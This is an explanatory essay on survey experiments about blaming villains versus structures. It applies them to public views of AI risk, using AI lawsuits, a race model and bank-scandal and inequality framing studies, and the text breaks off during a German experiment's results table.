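# Blaming villains or blaming structures: what framing experiments show about public judgement of AI risk

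## What blaming a villain or a structure means, and how experiments test it

In research on public opinion, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features over others. Some frames concern blame. People can agree that a product did harm, and on the sequence of events, but still disagree about what caused it. Political scientists and psychologists have run experiments since the 1980s to find out whether presenting the cause differently changes what people want done. Artificial intelligence is a newer subject for these experiments, and the same facts about it can easily fit two different explanations of a harm.

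OpenAI released the model GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT in 2024. The following year, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company. As the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported, the family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release forward to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". A later complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), alleges in more detail that Altman, facing competition and afraid of falling behind, personally overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week.

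Suppose all of this is true. One writer could make it a story about a reckless company whose chief executive knew what his safety staff wanted and chose to beat a rival instead. Another could write about a race in which Google was close behind, a firm that tested for months while its rivals released products would lose users to them, and anyone else in Altman's position would have felt the same pressure and probably given in to it.

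Blaming the reckless company uses a villain frame, a description that traces a harm to identifiable people or organisations who did wrong. Blaming the race uses a structure frame, a description that traces a harm to rules, incentives or institutions that would lead most actors to do the same. Both writers can use every fact in the complaint, but they disagree about what a different chief executive would have done.

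Both ways of talking appear in recent lawsuits over AI. When eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that the company "is hurting kids" and lying to Iowans. OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A month later California also sued, over what it called deceptive safety claims. The state called the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

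### Why each firm races

The race is a coordination failure, a structural cause in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had acted together. A small table of invented numbers shows how this works. Two firms each decide whether to test a new model for months or release it early. Each number combines the effects on a firm's profits, lawsuits and reputation, and higher numbers are better for the firm.

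| | Firm B tests for months | Firm B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests for months** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A releases early** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Firm A expects B to test, it gets 3 by testing too and 4 by releasing early. If it expects B to release early, it gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing early. Early release pays better either way. Firm B faces the same numbers, so both release early and get 2 each, although both would have had 3 if they had both tested. (The people whom an untested product hurts do not appear in the table at all. The firms lose by their own reckoning.)

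If a government fines every firm that releases early, and the fine is 2, early release brings 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a hasty one. Testing still brings 3 and 1, so both firms test. If the government fines only Firm A, A tests, but B still releases early because doing so earns it 4 instead of 3, and an untested product reaches the public. The result is the same if a more careful chief executive takes over at A.

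All of this depends on the numbers in the table. If the 4 were 2.5, a firm would gain nothing by rushing ahead of a careful rival. Each firm would then test if it trusted the other to test, and one that rushed anyway would have much less of an excuse. So a writer who tells the GPT-4o story as a race is making a factual claim that waiting would have badly hurt OpenAI. Altman's alleged fear of falling behind does not establish that claim.

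Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who regulate it, is also a structural cause, but it does not require a race and could exist in a market with one firm.

### Where the distinction comes from

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied blame by showing people different television news reports. *Is Anyone Responsible?* (Iyengar, 1991) examined coverage of crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, and distinguished two kinds of frame. An episodic frame presents an issue through a particular person or event, while a thematic frame uses background, trends and statistics. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), Iyengar argued that television's reliance on episodic reports leads viewers to hold private individuals responsible for problems such as poverty, and hides the part political leaders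 play.

The evidence for this was weaker than its reputation suggests. Springer and Harwood (2014) note in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes* that viewers of episodic reports on poverty leaned towards blaming the poor, but that these findings were not statistically significant. They also cite a 2004 study by Dhavan Shah and colleagues, who suspected that Iyengar had combined two contrasts, one between a specific instance and an enduring problem, and the other between an individual's situation and the condition of society.

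Because of that objection, Iyengar's results should not be read as results about villains and structures. Episodic and thematic reports differ in how much they cover, whereas villain and structure frames differ in what they present as the cause of the harm. A report on a single lawsuit can attribute the harm to the race between AI firms, and a report full of industry statistics can attribute it to executives who ignored warnings. The individual in an episodic report on poverty is also usually poor, whereas the individual in a villain frame has power and misused it. Someone who blames a poor man for his poverty may think there is nothing for the government to do, while someone who blames a chief executive for a dangerous product may think there is plenty for it to do.

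FrameWorks Institute's *The Case for Explanatory Stories* (2020) includes an episodic story with a structural cause. The institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues, tested two stories about Maria, a woman without dental insurance who could not afford treatment and whose oral health declined. The story that told only what happened to her had no distinguishable effect on readers' sense of collective responsibility. The other story added the systemic causes of her situation and some possible policies, and its readers saw a clearer role for public systems. Maria was in both stories, so her presence cannot explain the difference. It might come from the added causes or the added policies, but this comparison cannot show which.

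Iyengar's earlier article *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989) distinguishes responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. This distinction carries over better to AI risk. For example, a reader can put all the blame on OpenAI and still want Congress to fix the problem.

In the same year the political scientist Deborah Stone published a typology of causal stories, the accounts that people in politics give of where a problem came from. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, lists her four kinds of cause as accidental, inadvertent, mechanical and intentional. An accident is nobody's fault. In an intentional story someone knowingly did harm, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* has the example of companies that chose profits over controlling their pollution. Inadvertent causes lie in between: in the measles coverage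 they were parents who did not understand the value of vaccination and officials who did not realise that budget cuts would spread disease. (A mechanical cause works through something that carries out a person's will without judgement of its own, such as a machine or a rigid routine.)

A villain frame is mostly an intentional story. A race fits Stone's typology less neatly. It looks inadvertent, since each firm acts on purpose but none wants the result. But the parents and officials in the measles stories did not know better, while racing firms may know exactly what they are doing. Stone's reason for sorting causes applies to both frames. Every problem has a long line of causes, and the MIT course notes for *Science, Politics, & Environmental Policy* summarise her point that the choice of which one to address decides who bears the responsibility and the burden of reform.

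In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought structure into the discussion of AI. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm and on a single agent who could have acted otherwise. Their structural perspective starts from situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk, as with Firm A and its new chief executive.

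Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show how structural pressures can lead to harm, but a prosecutor could use the same findings to blame the particular people who switched off the brake.

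Misuse, in their sense, is narrower than a villain frame because the wrongdoer is always whoever uses the system. Users are also where the public tends to look first, according to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). A villain frame can also blame the developer, as in a story about GPT-4o where the villain is the firm that built it.

### How a survey experiment works

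In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the texts.

Springer and Harwood, for example, recruited 218 students at one American university and kept 197 for the analysis. Three groups read an article in favour of abolishing Social Security, the US public pension. One version used statistics to make the case. The other two described a retiree who supported abolition, either a 73-year-old chief executive who chose to retire or a 65-year-old whose memory problems forced him to. Springer and Harwood kept the length, background information and number of arguments the same. The fourth group read about personality genes in bees. It was the control group, which gets a neutral text or none so that researchers can compare the other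 groups with it. Students who read about a retiree supported abolition more than students who read the statistics.

The study also illustrates two problems with such experiments. Springer and Harwood meant one retiree to seem typical of older people and the other unusual, but when they checked, students found the two men equally typical. They also reported mediation, a statistical claim that a text changed an attitude by first changing something else. Here it was the belief that individuals are responsible for their own retirement, and the claim held only for the article about the chief executive. But the researchers randomly assigned only the articles, so students who came away with that belief may also have differed from their classmates in other ways. The same weakness affects any claim that a villain raised support for regulation by making people angry.

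How much an experiment can show about blaming villains or structures depends largely on which texts it compares. Suppose one group reads about a reckless AI company whose product hurt someone, another reads about an unrelated topic, and the first group is more supportive of regulation. Blaming the company may have caused the difference, but so may the news of the harm. To separate these effects, researchers need a text that reports the harm without giving a cause, or two texts that report the same harm but give different causes. An experiment on bank scandals in six countries used five versions of its text. The texts should also contain the same amount of new information, which is hard to achieve. *Framing social policy preferences*, a 2026 review of experiments, found that researchers had labelled very similar texts "framing" in some studies, "priming" in others and "information" in still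 others.

Since one survey uses a five-point scale and the next a hundred-point one, researchers often express an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is a measure of how widely answers are spread, and the calculation is short:

effect in SDs = (average in the group that read the text − average in the control group) ÷ SD

*Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* reports an experiment with four groups and nearly 1,600 respondents, who rated how much patients were to blame for the cost and complexity of health care. The control group averaged 2.33 (SD 1.11), and a group that read a text about unaffordable care averaged 2.05 (SD 1.09). Dividing the difference of −0.28 by the pooled SD of about 1.10 gives an effect of about −0.25 SD.

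If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the average reader of that text would be at about the 40th percentile of the control group for blaming patients. If one person were picked at random from each group, the reader of the text would blame patients less than the other person about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the text had no effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and many researchers still do.

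Statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect. The P-value for this difference was .004, which means that if the text had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about four times in a thousand. Another group, which read what the researchers called the dominant narrative, blamed patients slightly more than the control group did (2.48), but the P-value was .246, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents usually answer minutes after they read, so even a solid effect may be gone by the following week.

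### What researchers measure

Support for regulation is the outcome campaigners care about most. Researchers usually measure it by asking how far people agree with particular proposals, such as compulsory safety tests, and averaging the answers. Some ask only whether government should do more. These measures can give different results, because a person can want more regulation but dislike every proposal in the survey. Issue salience, meaning how important a person says an issue is to them, is a separate outcome. A text may make an issue more important to someone without changing which policy they prefer.

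Researchers measure trust in firms by asking people how much they trust a company, or a whole industry, to do what is right or to put safety before profit. The choice between asking about a company and asking about the industry matters because a story about OpenAI could lower trust in OpenAI without changing trust in its rivals, or could even raise trust in them.

Fatalism is the belief that nothing people or governments do can prevent a harm. Researchers ask people whether they agree with statements to that effect, or measure the opposite belief, efficacy, which is the belief that one's own action, or collective action, can change an outcome. A structure frame could plausibly weaken people's belief in their own action while strengthening their belief in collective action.

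### What each description might do

The main argument for naming a villain is that it makes people angry. *Framing the Origins of COVID-19* reviews studies in which blaming an identifiable person or group provoked anger and a desire for retribution, particularly when people assumed that the target had acted freely. People were also more willing to protest when the blame was more specific, whether or not it was accurate. Naming a villain also makes a problem look solvable, because people can be made to stop doing what they chose to do. In *Mastering the art*, a guide to telling stories about policy, Jones advises writers to establish cause and effect because that "allows blame, which in turn facilitates solutions".

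But anger at a culprit may be satisfied once the culprit is punished. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list punishing culpable individuals among the remedies that come to mind when people look only at the last link in the causal chain. In the table above, that remedy is the fine on Firm A alone. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* similarly argues that blaming individuals favours case-by-case solutions over universal reforms. That argument concerns people whom society blames for their own misfortunes, though, and may not apply to a large company. Readers who are furious with OpenAI might want a law that also covers Google.

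A structure frame makes a law the obvious remedy. If most firms would have done the same, punishing one of them achieves little, and the remedy has to bind them all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that changing everyone's behaviour together is often the most effective policy in such situations, and sometimes the only one. Firms might even welcome such a law. Both firms in the table would, because the fine moves each of them from 2 to 3.

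The worry is that describing AI risk as structural also leads people to blame firms less. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* argues that people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, and reduce one party's share when they find another party to blame. Logically they need not, since two assassins who independently shoot the mayor, in the paper's example, are each fully responsible for her death. People may still blame "competition" and so blame firms less. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, thought that the word "structural" already suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people who call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents still blame Boeing. If he is right, a structure frame could both raise support for regulation and protect trust in firms.

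It could also make the problem look hopeless. A legislature can set rules for firms within its borders, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority above countries can set rules for a race between them. In the table, both firms stop as soon as the fine applies to both. But a reader who learns that any firm or country would lose ground by stopping alone, and never hears about the fine, may wrongly conclude that nobody can stop.

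## Bank scandals told five ways in six countries

Banks are a useful subject for experiments on blame because few people have firm views about banking rules. For *Banklash* (2023), Culpepper, Jung and Lee gave people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US news articles about real bank scandals, then asked how strictly government should treat banks. In each country, at least 40% of respondents said they understood the main issues in finance and banking only slightly well or not well at all.

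The researchers ran a panel survey, questioning the same people several times. The first wave, early in 2020, recorded the backgrounds and existing attitudes of 27,673 people, which Culpepper and colleagues give as their total sample. Only 17,474 people took part in the second wave, which contained the main experiment. Each read one of eight randomly assigned articles. The results below come from the roughly 13,200 who read either a control article or one of five articles about a scandal.

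### The five articles

In each country, all five scandal articles were about the same bank: Westpac in Australia, Société Générale in France, Deutsche Bank in Germany, UBS in Switzerland, Lloyds in the UK and Wells Fargo in the US. The researchers took much of the language from press coverage. The control article was ordinary business news about a familiar non-bank company, such as Carrefour in France or Office Depot in the US.

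| Article | Content | Effect on support for regulation (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scandal | The bank's misconduct, with no mention of politics | 0.10 |
| Left-party comment | The scandal, plus statements by a party of the left | 0.10 |
| Right-party comment | The scandal, plus statements by a party of the right | 0.13 |
| Regulatory capture | The scandal, plus the banks' influence over government, for example through people who move between senior jobs in both | 0.12 |
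| Individual victim | The scandal, told through one person it hurt | 0.11 |

To measure support for regulation, the researchers asked how far people agreed with six statements. One was that bank executives whose excessive risks endanger jobs and the economy should go to jail. The others dealt with executives' bonuses, the danger that heavy regulation makes credit scarce, tax loopholes, former officials who take jobs at banks they used to regulate, and the power to punish banks that take advantage of consumers. They combined the answers into one score from 1 to 5, with higher scores showing more support for strict regulation.

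All five articles raised the score by a statistically significant amount. The effects were between 13% and 17% of a standard deviation, which is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. A random reader of one of the articles would want stricter regulation than a random member of the control group about 54 or 55 times in 100.

A sixth article praised the bank's chief executive and ended with an argument for policies that banks favour. It had no significant effect. So mentioning a bank is probably not enough to make people want regulation, although the praise could have cancelled out such an effect.

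The differences between the five scandal articles were not significant. With about 2,200 readers per article, the difference between any two effects is uncertain by roughly 0.05 in each direction, and by a little more with survey weights. The capture article's effect was 0.02 larger than the plain scandal article's, so its true advantage could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.07, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Large differences between the articles are therefore unlikely.

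Lee told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that he had had "a very strong hunch" that the victim's story would do best, partly from his years as a political organiser. In the experiments, including victims added little to the effect of a simple account of what the company had done.

### Countries and a second set of scandals

When Culpepper and colleagues combined the five scandal articles and looked at each country separately, they found significant effects in Australia, France, Germany and the US. The effects in Switzerland and the UK were positive but not significant, and they did not differ significantly from those in the other four countries. The researchers had not preregistered any predictions about differences between countries, and they say they cannot distinguish the variation from statistical noise.

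In the third wave, between August and October 2020, the researchers tested the capture article again with a different bank in each country, such as Commonwealth Bank in Australia, Wirecard in Germany and Goldman Sachs in the US. Across the six countries combined, it raised support for regulation by 0.06, a significant effect but only half that of the earlier capture article. The effect was 0.09 or 0.10 in Australia, France and the UK, though the Australian effect disappears in some alternative analyses. Germany, Switzerland and the US showed no effect.

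The researchers attribute the German result to the particular article they used, and the American one to the heated election season of September 2020. Switzerland showed no significant effect of the capture article in either wave, which they attribute to trust in big banks. That trust averaged 4.00 on a nine-point scale in Switzerland and between 2.91 and 3.58 in the other countries. These explanations are plausible, but with six countries that differ in many ways, it is easy to find an explanation for any that don't respond.

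### How close this comes to villain against structure

The plain scandal article and the capture article are fairly comparable. Both described Wells Fargo's misconduct to American readers, but only the capture article also described a political system that had grown too close to the banks. The capture article's effect was no smaller than the plain scandal article's, though it should have been smaller if a structural cause made readers excuse the bank and so want less regulation.

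But readers of the capture article still had a villain, because the bank had cheated its customers in both versions. The experiment therefore compares a story about a villain with a story about a villain and a structure. No group read about the same harm without the wrongdoing. The capture article may even have added villains, namely the officials who went easy on banks and later took jobs with them.

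Regulatory capture also explains only why nobody stopped the bank, and leaves open why the bank cheated in the first place. A story about competition would answer that second question: the bank sold bad products because its rivals did, and an honest bank would have lost business to them. That is the explanation most likely to make a bank look less guilty, and none of the five articles was built around it. (Another experiment by Culpepper and others, with 7,426 people in the same six countries, described the whole economy as rigged in favour of the rich.)

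The choice of questions may also have helped the capture article, which described people moving between government and banks, because one of the six statements was about such moves. That statement counts for less than most of the others in the combined score, so the advantage is probably slight. More important, a single score can hide differences between remedies. A plain scandal might increase support for jailing executives while the capture article increases support for rules on former officials, and the two averages could still be the same.

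An earlier summary of the research put more emphasis on political capture. The abstract for Culpepper's 2021 talk, *Does Media Coverage of Bank Scandals Increase Preferences for Financial Regulation?*, said that coverage connecting scandals to political capture "shifts preferences the most consistently". The abstract of the published paper omits this claim and says only that scandal coverage raises support for regulation. The claim does appear later in the paper, as the reason for choosing the capture article for the third wave.

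The two versions are compatible, because an article can have a significant effect in more countries than the others without having a larger average effect. But consistency across countries is weak evidence here. Each article had roughly 300 to 400 readers per country, and with groups that small, a true effect of 0.11 would reach significance only about half the time. If all five articles were equally effective, chance could easily determine which one had a significant effect in the most countries. The researchers had expected much clearer results because they planned the study around an earlier effect of 0.4, about a third of a standard deviation. The third wave cannot settle the question, because it had no plain scandal article to compare with the capture article.

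### Goldman Sachs and the Australian banks

Two earlier experiments by Culpepper and Lee used articles that contrast more sharply. One, reported in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, was a 2016 online survey in the US about the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Some articles focused on its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, and on how the bank made its deals, while others focused on the regulation of conflicts of interest. Compared with the control group, people who read about Blankfein as the face of banking felt more negative emotions, wanted more market regulation and blamed banks more for the financial crisis.

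This is the closest thing to a pure villain frame in the three bank studies, yet a story about one man at one bank led people to blame banks in general and to want rules for the market. That counts against the worry that naming a culprit draws attention away from wider reform. It does not show that Blankfein's personal story worked better than the articles about regulation, because the reported comparison is with the control group. There is also a limit to how far the effect spreads. In CORDIS's *The political and policy consequences of the financial crisis*, a later summary of the group's research, Culpepper says that financial scandals did not make people want more general market regulation or more redistribution.

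The Australian experiment took place just after the Banking Royal Commission, a public inquiry, had spent most of 2018 exposing misconduct. For *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, Culpepper and Lee surveyed 1,200 people and used three articles.

The victim article reported that Commonwealth Bank had charged fees to clients who had died, in some cases for more than a decade, and ended with a call to break up the big banks. The punishment article was about the weakness of the regulator, ASIC, and ended with a call for heavy fines and jail. The capture article repeated shortened material from both, then argued that governments of either party did not seem to want tough regulators.

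Culpepper and Lee expected the capture article to be the least effective because it mixed two messages and Australian newspapers had seldom told the story that way. In the whole sample, none of the three articles had a significant effect on support for regulation. Among people who identified with no political party, however, the capture article significantly increased support for breaking up banks and taking them to court, although it had proposed neither. The victim and punishment articles each ended by proposing one of these measures, but had no such effect on this group.

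The Australian study is only weak evidence that the structure framing outperformed the villain framing, because the numbers are small. A quarter of the sample had no party, or about 60 people per group. With groups that small, only an effect of about a third of a standard deviation or more would count as significant, and significant estimates tend to be too large. The lack of an effect in the whole sample is also weak evidence, because with about 240 people per group the study would usually have missed effects as small as those in *Banklash*. Culpepper and Lee advise great caution in generalising from the study.

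### Anger

The usual explanation for these effects is anger. The research group's report to its European Union funder, CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, states that anger mediates the effect of scandal stories and that this finding was published in *Banklash*. However, the main text of *Banklash* does not analyze anger as a mediator. It considers whether the articles taught readers something new or merely reminded them of bank misconduct, and finds somewhat more support for learning.

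Details of a mediation analysis do appear in the Australian study. On a five-point scale, the victim and capture articles raised anger and disgust by about one point each, and the punishment article by somewhat less. The comparison group had answered a question about their feelings towards economic news. (People who were simply asked about bankers, with no article, were angrier than that group too.)

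Culpepper and Lee then estimated how much of the capture article's effect on people without a party came from making them angry. The article raised their anger by 0.92 points, and each extra point of anger was associated with 0.28 more support for regulation, so the effect through anger was about 0.25. The rest of the article's effect was −0.19, which left a total of only 0.06. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the article would have lowered support for regulation if it had not made anyone angry. The figures for disgust are similar.

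As with other mediation claims, a hidden influence could explain the link between anger and support for regulation. Readers who already disliked banks, for example, may have both become angrier and wanted stricter rules. Culpepper and Lee calculated that such influences would reduce the effect through anger to zero if they produced a correlation of 0.35 between the unexplained parts of anger and of support for regulation. They call the result potentially fragile.

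Anger alone was not enough to change opinion on regulation. All three articles angered supporters of both main parties and people with no party by similar amounts, but only one article changed opinion, and only in one of those groups. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that anger helps when readers also have a reason to think government should act. Testing this directly would require changing people's anger without changing what they learn about the bank.

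### Trust and fatalism

*Banklash* cannot show whether scandals reduce trust in banks or whether a structural explanation protects that trust. The researchers asked about trust in the first wave, before anyone had read an article, and used the answers as background information. The University of Oxford's announcement of a talk, *How the Public Responds to Media Representations of Bankers*, lists trust in banks among the outcomes of pilot experiments in the US and the UK, but gives no results.

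None of the three studies reports fatalism or efficacy as an outcome. The Australian capture article comes closest, because it ended pessimistically, with "Waiting for governments to create effective regulators appears unlikely". That pessimism did not stop readers without a party from moving towards wanting tough action against banks, though they may have doubted that government would ever act.

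### From scandal to law

Effects of a sixth of a standard deviation would not normally change a law, but Culpepper and Lee argue that scandals matter because they make many people pay attention at once. Companies usually win fights over technical rules because few voters are watching. After a scandal, politicians who side with the company risk angering voters, and someone with a proposal ready can get it passed.

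Their main example is the Dodd–Frank Act, the large American reform of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of their book *Billionaire Backlash*, retells the story. In April 2010 the bill was stuck in the Senate, where Republicans were blocking a vote with a filibuster to win concessions. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about internal emails in which staff disparaged products the bank was selling to its own clients. He asked the chief financial officer how he felt when he read them, and the officer replied that it was "very unfortunate to have on email". The filibuster collapsed almost overnight, and Dodd–Frank became law within three months.

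According to Culpepper and Lee, nobody in Congress changed their mind about the bill, and Republicans still opposed it but did not want to be seen defending Goldman Sachs. If that is right, the hearing worked by making opposition politically damaging, which a survey about regulation does not measure. The experiments support one step in the argument, that news of a scandal somewhat increases public support for regulation. The rest of the argument relies on the timing of events, and the financial crisis was still recent in 2010, so it may also explain what happened.

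The gains may also fade. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd–Frank, including Silicon Valley Bank, which fell into crisis in 2023. Culpepper told Grossmann that he expects companies to weaken rules like this once the public stops paying attention. Prospect's reviewer argues that the book's most convincing cases are at least ten years old, and that a more divided public and press have since made it harder for everyone to draw the same lesson from a scandal.

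The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 supports this. Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty of fraud, but they disagreed about the cause of the collapse. Prospect reports that in a survey soon afterwards, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor to the Democrats, which gave Republicans a further reason to blame him rather than poor regulation.

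## Blaming the economic system: demand for policy and the feeling of control

Every scandal article in the bank experiments described wrongdoing by a bank, but a story can also blame the economy as a whole. Such a story might make readers want government to do more, make them feel powerless, or both. Someone can want a wealth tax and be sure that the rich will never allow one.

### The rigged economy

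In *‘The Economy is Rigged’*, Culpepper, Shandler and colleagues (2024) tested a story of this kind on 7,426 people in the same six countries as *Banklash*, with 1,159 to 1,337 in each. They cut a 2018 article by the economist Joseph Stiglitz from more than 3,300 words to under 400. People given the shortened article read that a small elite was pulling away from everyone else, that governments had bailed out bankers and cut taxes for companies that avoid paying them, and that the rules of the economy favour the rich. Each country's version used some national figures, and the American one included the figure that chief executives earn 361 times as much as the average worker. The control group read about the ordinary business of a large company.

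The researchers then asked how far people agreed with six statements about redistribution, on topics such as the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthiest and a yearly 2% tax on very large fortunes. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5. The article raised this score by 0.09 to 0.19 points in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK. The average effect was 18% of a standard deviation, about the same as for the bank scandals. It was also about as large as the difference in scores between people one step apart on an 11-point left-right scale, and it did not depend on readers' position on that scale.

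In the United States the score fell by 0.07, which was not significant. The American sample was large enough to make this result informative, since the upper end of the 90% confidence interval (−0.19 to 0.08 standard deviations) is less than half the average effect in the other countries.

The article presented statistics about inequality and explained them, while the control article did neither. Culpepper and colleagues argue that the explanation mattered, because earlier experiments that gave people only the statistics had barely changed their views. But those experiments used different texts and respondents, so the comparison is loose. At least one tested Americans, whom this article did not persuade either.

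### Why Americans did not respond

The researchers looked for an explanation in the same people's answers to an earlier wave of the survey. Notably, Americans were more likely than others to agree that government intervention "leads to too much red tape and creates new problems". The few Americans who disagreed became more favourable to redistribution after reading the article, while those who thought government highly inefficient became less favourable. In the other five countries, opinions about red tape made no difference to the effect.

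The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers found it by looking for an explanation after they had the main result, and they did not randomly assign people's opinions of government. Other differences between Americans who distrust government and those who don't may therefore explain the pattern, though the researchers ruled out party, racial attitudes and individualism.

Timing is another possibility. The experiment ran between August and October 2020, the same months in which the regulatory capture article from *Banklash* failed in the US. The researchers blamed that failure on the election season. Many Americans may also have found nothing new in the article. In Verasight's *76% of Americans say the U.S. economic system is rigged* (2026), three-quarters of adults agreed with its main claim, although that poll came six years later.

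If the explanation about government is right, it matters for any structure frame, because the usual remedy for a structural problem is a law. A reader who agrees that the structure is to blame but expects officials to make things worse has no reason to support the law.

### A rigged system has riggers

Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that their story of a rigged economy has "a villain (the rich), a victim (ordinary people)", and they expected it to work partly because it presents elites as causing inequality deliberately. In Deborah Stone's terms, it is an intentional story. In the story, the rules are to blame, as in a structure frame, but a particular group of people wrote them for their own benefit. The experiment therefore shows that blaming a whole class of people can raise demand for policy in most of these countries. It gives little idea of how people would respond to an AI race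 that none of the competitors wanted.

The researchers tested whether the article worked by turning people against elites. They combined six statements into a measure of belief in "elite domination". In the five countries where the article worked, it raised this measure by 0.087 points, and each extra point went with 0.324 more support for redistribution. Multiplying the two gives an effect of 0.028 through elite domination, or 17% of the total. So most of the effect came some other way, perhaps through a more general sense of unfairness.

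Even the 17% is uncertain. Culpepper and colleagues call it "fairly robust" because hidden influences would have to produce a correlation of 0.34 to reduce it to zero, but the Australian bank study had almost the same figure and called its result potentially fragile.

One of the six statements, that elections don't matter because things stay the same whoever wins, is close to political fatalism. Average agreement with the six statements rose in the five countries, along with support for redistribution. The average doesn't show whether agreement with this statement rose, but it suggests that readers can become more cynical about politics and demand more of it at the same time.

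### A financial network with nobody to blame

Chaudoin and Wilf came closer to a pure structure frame in *Interdependence, Networks, and Public Preferences* (presented in 2016, published in 2019). They started from the observation that most people cannot easily tell how a rule for banks would affect them personally, but that its indirect effects on other countries' policies or on the global financial network are often clearer.

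Their slides, *International Implications of National Financial Rules*, distinguish three arguments about such a rule. A "direct" argument covers only the rule's effects at home, an "interdependence" argument its effects on other countries, and a "network" argument its effects on the stability of the global financial system. In a survey experiment, people responded most strongly to the network argument, but elites tended to use the interdependence argument and often assumed that other countries would compete.

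None of these arguments involves anyone cheating, so the experiment suggests that people can care about a system without a culprit to be angry at. But the network argument is about what a rule would achieve, whereas a structure frame explains how a harm came about. A reader can want a more stable financial system without any view on what caused the last crisis. None of Chaudoin and Wilf's three arguments blamed bankers either, so the experiment cannot show whether stories that blame villains work better than stories that blame structures. The interdependence argument is the most like an AI race, but it was not the one people responded to most.

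### Enemies and the feeling of control

Psychologists have also studied blame because it may be comforting. According to compensatory control theory, people who feel they have lost control of their lives look for reassurance that the world is orderly. ISSEP's *Chaotic suffering, blame, and moral outrage* describes studies in which people recalled a time when they felt powerless, and then believed more strongly that God or the government was in control. A powerful enemy may provide the same reassurance, because it means somebody is causing what happens.

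*Blaming immigrants to enhance control* (Hirsch, Veit and Fritsche, 2021) summarises two experiments on this idea. Sullivan and colleagues (2010) threatened people's sense of control and found that they attributed more influence to their personal and political enemies. Rothschild and colleagues (2012) found that people blamed oil companies more for climate change when they felt less in control. On this theory, any scapegoat will do if it could believably have caused the harm.

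Both experiments show that a loss of control can lead to blame. A campaigner who hopes that blame will make people feel stronger relies on the reverse, that blame can increase people's feeling of control. Hirsch and colleagues point out that most research on the theory has not tested this.

*Who's to blame?* (2017), by the psychologist Marcin Bukowski and colleagues, reports three studies carried out during Spain's economic crisis. Jacobs describes two of them in *Assigning Blame for Our Economic Pain*. In the first, 111 students in Málaga reported whom they blamed for the crisis and how much control they felt they had. Those who blamed immigrants, or influential groups such as bankers, felt more in control. But Hirsch and colleagues cite a different study in which those who blamed immigrants felt less in control, so correlations of this kind are weak evidence of how blame relates to the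 feeling of control.

The second study was an experiment with 83 students in Granada. All read an invented news story in which experts predicted that the crisis would continue and that individuals would have no real means of controlling it. They then wrote down two ways the crisis affected their own lives that they could not control. One group then answered questions about how far bankers were to blame, a second about Roma, and a third about the global economic system. Students asked about bankers or Roma felt more personal control than those asked about the system.

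The groups had only about 28 students each, even fewer than in the Australian bank study, so the true effect may well be smaller than the measured one. The comparison also doesn't show whether thinking about bankers restored the students' sense of control or thinking about the global economy reduced it further.

### A larger test in Germany

Hirsch and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in December 2018 with 626 people fairly representative of the German population. Everyone read that a severe economic crisis was coming. Four groups then each answered a few questions about one topic (immigrants, managers, globalisation or their own German identity), while a fifth went straight to the questions about control. The table compares the first four groups with the fifth.

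| Questions people answered first | Difference in feeling of control (scale of 1 to 7) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Are immigrants to blame? | 0.45 | .006 |
| Are managers to blame? | 0.28 | .084 |
| Is globalisation to blame? | 0.15 | .382 |
| How German do you feel? | 0.10 | .573 |

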